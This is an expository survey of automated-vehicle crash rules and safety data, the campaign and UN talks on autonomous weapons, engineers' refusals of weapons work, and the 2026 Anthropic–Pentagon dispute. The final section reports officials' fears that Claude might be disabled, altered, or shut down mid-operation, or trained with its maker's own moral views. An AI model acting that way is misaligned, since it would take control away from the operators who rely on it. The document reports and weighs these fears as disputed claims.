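d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

The following car travels at speed v_r and the one in front at v_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can (b_max) while the following car accelerates at rate a throughout its reaction time ρ, then brakes only moderately (b_min). If both travel at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, acceleration of 2 and braking rates of 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 40 metres. A car that stays further back can't run into the one in front as long as these assumptions hold.

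Under RSS, manoeuvres A and B are both acceptable if they keep the required distances, and the car can pick the quicker one. If a distance becomes unsafe, the car must respond in a prescribed way, usually by braking. This is easier for an engineer to test and for a court to understand than a weighted sum. But somebody still has to choose the reaction time and braking rates, and smaller margins put more risk on other people. The goal is also only that the car should never be to blame for a crash, which is weaker than minimising injuries. A pedestrian who crosses in the wrong place relies on the last RSS rule for protection.

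The UN's regulation on Level 3 lane-keeping systems, R157, takes a similar approach to swerving. As Hölzer explains, a car may swerve to avoid a collision only if three conditions hold:

1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users.
2. It doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path.
3. It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

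These conditions rule out nearly every crash dilemma, because a car may not swerve into one person to save five. Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default at Level 4 as well, since software can't reliably predict what will happen after a swerve. Davnall had reached a similar conclusion from the physics of tyres. Hölzer's employer would find this policy convenient, because it means a manufacturer never has to defend a choice of victim. The policy is still sensible for now, though the argument for it weakens as prediction improves.

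Hölzer also found a possible error in the case for counting lives. In a 2025 book on regulating such dilemmas, Paulo and Kirchmair called the preference for saving the larger group perhaps their most important finding. They reported that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's study kept this preference even when they could choose equal treatment. According to Hölzer, the supplementary data appear to show that 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save more lives. If he is right, the study gives little support to a law requiring cars to swerve towards the smaller group.

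Outsiders can't check how most commercial cars handle any of this. Mobileye published its formulas and the Munich team published its code, but no operator of driverless taxis is publicly known to have released its planner's weights or limits. The German commission wanted guidance on programming to be as transparent as possible and an independent body to review it. Under the government's bill, a manufacturer has to assess the risks and make a binding declaration to the licensing authority that the vehicle meets the requirements. Road users such as cyclists won't learn much from this process, though the authority may.

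### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. It doesn't rank principles for crashes. While an approved system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences, and a company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A safety driver testing an unapproved vehicle, like Rafaela Vasquez, would still be exposed to prosecution. The government planned to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027.

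US federal law has mostly regulated equipment, such as brakes and airbags, and has left driving to the states. Since 2021 the federal road-safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated systems, and it can order recalls of defective ones. Through 2025 federal law had no counterpart to the German rule on personal features. The US therefore had less law than Germany on how driverless taxis should treat people in a crash, although Germany had almost no such taxis and the US had more than any other country except China.

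### Whether the cars are safer

The German commission accepted automated cars on condition that they do less harm than human drivers. Waymo has published the most detailed evidence on whether automated cars meet that condition. In 2025 its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human crash rates in the same areas. They calculated the human rates from police reports and mileage data, limited them to similar roads, and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

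Waymo's own staff chose the benchmark, and their correction for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate, although some correction is needed. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It would be harder for Waymo to outperform the careful and competent driver described in the British Act, and police reports don't identify which drivers meet that standard. But errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to account for all of an 85% difference.

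Driving 56.7 million miles is not enough to establish a low death rate. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below average.

The figures for pedestrians and cyclists matter for fairness as well as safety. Hölzer warns that fewer crashes overall could hide a shift of risk from people inside cars to people outside them. Waymo's results don't show such a shift, since injuries to pedestrians and cyclists fell about as steeply as serious injuries overall. But the results can't show whether a different planner would have protected pedestrians and cyclists even better.

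## Human control over weapons: policy, negotiation and war (2012–2026)

Germany took four years to turn its commission's advice on automated cars into law. Opponents of autonomous weapons have wanted international limits since 2009, and in November 2026 governments extended the drafting by two years, for a document that may not be binding.

### From a committee to a campaign

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of academics including Sharkey and his colleagues, gained influence by joining organisations that knew how to get weapons banned. Human Rights Watch had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. In April 2013, five months after publishing *Losing Humanity*, it launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London with the committee and other groups. By October 2025 the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, reported more than 270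 member organisations in over 70 countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

The argument changed because campaigners needed a demand that covered weapons armies might soon buy, whereas Sparrow had written about machines that form their own goals. Article 36, a British group in the coalition, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. The phrase probably lasted partly because it concerns what people must do, so better machine vision doesn't weaken the demand as it weakens Sharkey's objection about sensing.

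In May 2014 governments held their first meeting on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The robot ethicists Arkin and Sharkey both spoke and gave conflicting advice. Arkin opposed a ban but favoured a moratorium until researchers knew whether the machines could do better than soldiers.

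### What makes control meaningful

Diplomats used the phrase for years without agreeing on a definition, which was part of its appeal. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and that responds to reasons. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

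1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons that people have for and against an action, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "System" here includes the operators and their organisation as well as the machine.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person who designed or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others can rightly hold that person responsible for them.

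Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. A rough test of tracking is whether changing a morally important fact would change the outcome.

When a naval officer picks out an enemy warship and fires a homing missile at it, the missile serves his reasons as long as it hits that ship, but it can't respond to anything new in flight. If the crew surrender half a minute later, it will hit them anyway, as a shell would. This hardly matters over empty water, because few relevant facts can change in so short a time. The same missile could fail the tracking condition in a strait full of ferries if it can't tell a ferry from a frigate. The tracing condition holds if the officer knows what the missile is likely to confuse. Whether people control the missile therefore depends on where they use it and who fires it, so a treaty that only listed permitted weapons would miss much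 of the problem.

Suppose an operator selects a lorry through a drone's camera, and the radio link fails just before the drone gets there. If the drone breaks off, people have kept control, but the flight is wasted. If it continues to the lorry, the case resembles the missile, except that the operator can no longer call off the attack if a child walks up. If it searches for a different target, nobody has considered the reasons for and against attacking that one, and tracking depends on whether the software can recognise everything that would make the attack wrong, which it probably can't in a village. The commander who chose this third design could still satisfy tracing if he understood it, but an operator who had never heard of it could not, and he might well become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

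In the last case, software proposes people to attack and an officer approves each one within seconds, so a human is in the loop throughout. If the officer would approve a baker as readily as a rocket crew, his approval adds nothing, and only the software can respond to the reasons against killing the baker. Tracking then fails unless the software is extremely good. Tracing might still succeed through a commander who set the pace and knows the error rate. That commander would be clearly responsible for the system, even though nobody meaningfully controls it.

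The definition is more useful for exposing sham control than for setting a standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold for how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and lawyers and commanders may disagree about which reasons are relevant. Their account also permits more than many campaigners would like. Arkin hoped that machines with an ethical governor might one day recognise every morally important fact. A weapon that did so could meet both conditions without anyone approving the particular attack, though Asaro would still call the killing arbitrary.

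### The Pentagon's alternative

On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch released *Losing Humanity*, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Officials must have drafted the directive before the report came out, so the report can't have caused it. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept that phrase.

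In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American diplomats defended using the word "judgment" rather than "control". They pointed out that someone who controls every function of a weapon, but reflexively presses a button whenever it recommends a strike, exercises hardly any judgment. A commander can also use good judgment in launching a missile that nobody can steer afterwards. Both points are fair, but they apply only to a crude idea of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also say that the button-presser lacks meaningful control.

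The larger difference is over who decides how much human involvement is enough. "Appropriate" has no fixed minimum, and American officials have said that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the mission. The Pentagon therefore judges its own weapons case by case. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each target.

It asks more of developers than that vagueness suggests. They have to:

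- verify the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt
- show that it will complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions
- reduce the likelihood and the consequences of failures, including an enemy taking over the weapon
- give trained operators an interface they can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear ways to switch functions on and off

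The 2023 version adds the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which its staff should be able to audit a system's data and methods. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised defences that protect a ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

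Much of the directive resembles what Murphy and Woods wanted from civilian robot makers in 2009, especially its requirements for the interface and for weapons that stop when they reach their limits. Uber's test car in Tempe would have struggled to meet them. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that lost its communications link was not allowed to choose a target that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The directive does least to constrain an officer who approves targets in seconds, because it governs weapons, and software that only recommends targets is arguably not a weapon.

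The policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but by late September the Pentagon had not published a new version, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation.

### Two tiers and three votes

In 2016 the parties to the weapons convention set up a group of governmental experts, and in 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. This principle was easy for governments to accept because it required little of them. The British Principles of Robotics contain nearly the same rule.

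Most supporters of a treaty want it to have two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The Red Cross set out an influential version in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict. It would limit the targets and situations in which other autonomous weapons could be used, as well as where and for how long, and require that people be able to supervise them and intervene. Some governments prefer a narrower ban that covers only weapons that can't be used in line with the laws of war. That would add little, since using such weapons is already illegal.

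In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross made a joint appeal on autonomous weapons. In it, according to Stop Killer Robots, Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". The General Assembly then passed its first resolution on the subject, and another each year through 2025.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
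|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2024 resolution created a separate UN forum for discussion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The United States supported the first two resolutions but voted against the one in 2025. China, Poland and Türkiye were among the seven countries that abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

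These majorities overstate support for a treaty because the resolutions ask for little. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) calls for the experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations" and only notes the Secretary-General's two-tier proposal. It stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" but does not mention meaningful human control. It even includes a version of Arkin's argument that new technology could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

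Support still grew in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports a committee vote of 156 to 5 in 2025, with 8 abstentions. The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the committee passed the next resolution in October 2026 with 163 votes in favour.

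A government can support human control and still vote against a resolution on it. Also in December 2025, the Assembly demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. Britain, France and the United States voted no, though in 2022 all three had promised to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States seems to have objected to the UN making rules at all. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation opposed a related resolution because it risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

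### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The weapons convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. On 5 September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Three weeks later the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had cut much from the text in about the last 15 hours of bargaining. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the report, says the cuts included requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that people review targets selected by AI.

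The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The cameras were off and campaigners had left the room. The American and Russian teams each had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. Tan's article for China's state news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's own directive. The United States was apparently unwilling to accept international rules similar to those it already imposed on itself.

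The deletions correspond closely to the philosophers' two conditions. Nobody can meet the tracing condition with a weapon too unpredictable to understand, and human review of AI-selected targets is the obvious safeguard when software can't track moral reasons on its own.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) followed the wording through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

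| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as a possible substitute for "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
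| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of who objected to what in closed meetings is partly second-hand. He reports that Russia's delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), independently confirmed the outcome. In it, advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty. The experts will draft a text during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate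 to negotiate.

Russia has given different reasons in different forums. In 2023 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the first resolution would undermine the work done under the weapons convention, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In 2026, inside the convention, it raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Lex International, quoted by Geo News, also counted India and Israel among the main opponents. China has said it favours a ban, but its definition would cover only weapons that nobody can switch off and that keep evolving by themselves.

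Distinction and proportionality apply to every attack, whatever the weapon, and a commander who releases a weapon he can't direct at a lawful target already breaks the law. But these rules, which some consider sufficient, don't settle how much he has to know about the software, how long an operator needs to examine a target, or how far a weapon may travel before someone checks again. Governments that want a treaty think the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting. JURIST reported that these governments were a majority at the conference. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though those that were only open to negotiating may be less committed than the total implies.

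Løvold concludes that willing states will have to write a treaty elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. They could do so without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would then not cover either country's weapons. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can differ only in software. Supporters reply that a treaty can still stigmatise a weapon among countries that never sign it. The landmine treaty arguably did that for years, though by late 2025 the UN was noting reports that several members planned to leave.

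### What armies have used

News reports on these talks often treat all armed drones as one category. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars, but many of those drones have a pilot who chooses every target. The best-known cases differ considerably in how much a machine decided and how much outsiders know.

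The first widely reported case came from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated a year earlier. The panel added that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers announced that a robot had killed people by itself for the first time.

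The panel established that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 was in Libya and described what the weapon could do. It neither said nor gave evidence that a particular Kargu had chosen its own target, or that one had killed anyone while doing so. The panel's phrase "remotely engaged" could equally describe an attack by a pilot. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone couldn't attack unless an operator pressed the button, although the company had advertised an autonomous mode. An autonomous attack in Libya is possible, but nobody has shown that one took place.

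In Gaza the dispute is about software that recommends targets. The Israeli military acknowledged in 2023 that it used a system called the Gospel to help produce targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that another system, Lavender, had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He wrote that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The military denied this, describing the tool as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently.

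If Abraham's figures are right, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 working days, and some 3,700 of the people on it were there by mistake. That isn't an estimate of deaths, because not everyone on the list was attacked. His sources had first-hand knowledge and broadly agreed with one another, but outsiders can't inspect the software or the approval records. Israel is known to have used AI to help find targets, but the speed of review and the error rate haven't been established.

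Lavender, as Abraham describes it, isn't an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and carried out the strikes. Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* quotes the campaign as saying that Israel's reported use of autonomous weapons and AI tools had caused "devastating and unacceptable harm". That statement groups autonomous weapons with AI tools, but a treaty would have to separate them. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets might not cover Lavender, so the deleted sentence about reviewing AI-selected targets mattered.

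The American military has moved the same way. InternetUA, again relaying the Washington Post, reports that the military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This average is a poor measure of how carefully people checked each target, because many analysts can work at once and some may have started long before the war.

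The war in Ukraine comes closest to fulfilling Sparrow's forecast that jamming would help to end human approval of every shot. Jamming is now constant there, and manufacturers on both sides have added software that keeps a drone on course to its target after it loses contact with its operator. Usually, a person has already chosen the target. This well-documented use is the second version of the lorry case, in which the operator has made the decision but can't take it back.

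There is much weaker evidence that drones in Ukraine also find and attack targets nobody has chosen. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had done this on a small scale, but the company had a commercial reason to say so, and nobody independently confirmed the attacks. By November 2026, according to the Associated Press, activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances in conflict zones but not widely deployed. Confirming such an attack would normally require the drone's log, which the army that launched it may not have recovered and has little reason to publish.

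## Engineers and companies that refuse weapons work (2015–2026)

Governments haven't agreed to ban autonomous weapons, but engineers and companies can still refuse to build them. A refusal that involves a sacrifice is better evidence of conviction than a signature, and the best-known early protest involved only signatures. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute (2015) released an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". By the institute's count, 20,171 people signed, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers.

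### One letter, several reasons

The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is also a leading voice on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, co-founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also signed, according to the centre's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). Robot ethicists signed too, and Asaro argued for a ban in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

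Asaro and Russell wanted the same ban on autonomous weapons for different reasons. Asaro thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill even one person. Russell worries most about how many people one attacker could kill. A massacre with rifles needs many people willing to shoot, but autonomous weapons remove that limit, so he regards them as potential weapons of mass destruction.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a small armed drone costs $500 and one in ten kills someone. Killing 100,000 people would take a million drones and $500 million. If people flew the drones and each pilot could manage ten a day, a one-day attack would need 100,000 pilots, many of whom might refuse or warn somebody. With autonomous drones, a few hundred technicians might be enough.

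Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about such an attack. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, replied that nobody was mass-producing these weapons for terrorists and that defenders could stop small drones with simple means such as nets. The war in Ukraine supports both men to some extent. Ukrainian factories now make more than a million drones a year, which makes Russell's quantities plausible, and soldiers there hang nets over roads to stop small drones.

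Researchers concerned with existential risk had a further reason. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2020 that autonomous weapons could make wars escalate faster than people could control, and that limiting them would set a precedent for governing more powerful AI. Someone could accept this argument without sharing Asaro's view of dignity. A few accurate autonomous weapons, each under a named commander, would still trouble Asaro but probably wouldn't worry Russell much.

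The signatories also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their field, much as Veruggio had feared for robotics. They asked governments to act but did not promise to refuse anything themselves. According to Stop Killer Robots, Max Tegmark, another founder of the institute, told a reporter that AI experts "don't want anything to do with this", but this was his description of the signatories, who had made no such commitment.

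In 2018 the institute organised a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals signed at first, including Google DeepMind and its founders. Nobody was appointed to check whether they kept the promise.

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

That year a protest by Google's employees changed what the company did. In 2017 the Pentagon had hired Google for Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The software did not choose targets or fire weapons, and Google described the work as non-offensive. Employees objected that the results could help the military decide whom to kill. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and about a dozen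 resigned.

Robot ethicists supported the employees. More than 1,000 academics signed an open letter that Asaro co-wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. It came out after the employees' letter, so it can't have started the protest, though it may have added to the pressure.

In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the Project Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai then published AI principles that included a promise not to develop weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google could arguably have kept Project Maven without breaking that promise, because injuring people is not the main purpose of software that labels objects in video. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

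Keeping the promise cost Google potential revenue. Maven was small, but according to internal emails that reporters obtained, it might grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It admitted that it also lacked some of the necessary certifications.

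The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became one of the main ones, and in 2024 it won a contract for the system worth up to $480 million. Although the protesters changed what Google did, there is little sign that they affected the military's capabilities.

Google dropped its weapons promise on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Hassabis had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge. Dropping the company's general rule against weapons didn't break his personal promise about autonomous weapons, but it made that promise harder to keep.

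Employees protested against military work again in 2024, with less success. Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with Israel, and a letter from around 200 DeepMind staff did not end Google's military contracts. One likely reason is that engineers had less bargaining power than in 2018, when companies were competing to hire them. Google had laid off thousands of people by 2024.

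### How many researchers object

The Google protesters were a small minority of the company, but surveys suggest that many specialists shared at least part of their view. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of these researchers, 58% strongly opposed others working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 20% strongly opposed work on military surveillance and 6% work on military logistics. Many opponents of autonomous weapons said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer took up such work.

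Zhang and colleagues got replies from only about 17% of the people they contacted, and those who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. Judging by the numbers at Google, it is also much easier to say in a survey that you would resign than to resign.

Other surveys found less hostility to the military as such. When Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked 160 American AI professionals about Pentagon-funded projects, about a quarter were negative and the rest were positive or neutral. Ryseff and colleagues (2022), at the RAND Corporation, found that software engineers were comfortable with a range of military uses of AI, but about a third of those at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. These surveys probably all predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which may have changed some people's minds.

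### The robot makers' promise

In October 2022 six robotics companies and organisations promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. Open Robotics' *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) names the other five as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree. Boston Dynamics and Unitree make four-legged "robot dogs", and people had already begun attaching guns to such robots.

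The signatories said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Their promise did not rule out selling unarmed robots to armies, and they said they would review customers' plans only "when possible". Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog had appeared at a 2021 trade show with a rifle on its back, did not sign.

Open Robotics, which maintains widely used free software for robots, admitted that its open licences made it "difficult, if not impossible" to stop people from building weapons with that software. It could only promise not to help them directly.

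Besides signing, Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots in its terms of sale, and it supported a Massachusetts bill to restrict armed robots, with exemptions for the military. Unitree's record is harder to judge. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it doesn't sell to the Chinese military. That could be true, since anyone can buy its robots from a dealer, but in that case the promise did not prevent the robot from being armed.

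### The case for taking part

Some engineers think refusal is the wrong choice. After the Maven protest, Palmer Luckey, who designed the Oculus virtual-reality headset, and Trae Stephens argued in the Washington Post that technology companies should stop shunning the military. Both had a financial stake in the issue because they had co-founded Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and other weapons.

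The case for weapons work has three main parts. The first is deterrence. A country that can inflict heavy losses on an invader is less likely to be invaded, and autonomous machines could let a small country hold off an enemy with far more soldiers. The second is precision. Luckey has said there is no moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armour. The third is that elected governments should decide how to fight, and that engineers who refuse substitute their own judgement for the voters'.

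Deterrence seems the most persuasive of these arguments to anyone who has watched Ukraine defend itself with drones. But it is a weaker argument for removing human approval, because most of those drones have a pilot. The comparison with landmines is fair but limited, because the choice in practice is often between an autonomous drone and a piloted one. Like Arkin's case for robot soldiers, the comparison also depends on software that can recognise the bus.

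The democratic argument is sound against an engineer who secretly sabotages a weapon but less convincing against one who resigns. Voters choose a government's policy without choosing who must carry it out. Supporters of taking part in weapons work might add that engineers inside a project can at least press for safeguards. In 2026 a company already working closely with the Pentagon pressed for them.

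### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was willing to do military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

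In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

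Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine were "vital to the defense of democracy", and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he said current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops do. He offered to help improve its reliability, and said the Pentagon had not accepted.

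Like Sharkey's doubts about sensing, and unlike Asaro's objection, this is a complaint that better software could remove. His refusal also didn't cover software that recommends targets for people to approve. The military reportedly used Claude that way on the first day of the war with Iran, the day after Anthropic's deadline expired.

The government objected mainly to giving Anthropic a say in military operations. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and that it had asked for a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have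 to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander could reasonably find that requirement unworkable.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on risks to national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
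| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| On the risk | No evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down Claude once the military had it | Reasonable to fear that restricted models might fail during operations |
| On free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism | No unlawful retaliation |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin thought the government's own behaviour undermined its case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands, and its case rested on distrust of Anthropic. The government still feared that the company might secretly train its own moral views into a future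 model. That is possible in principle, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

The appeals court majority in Washington deferred more to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit to control a weapon. Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

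The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the San Francisco ruling. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree.

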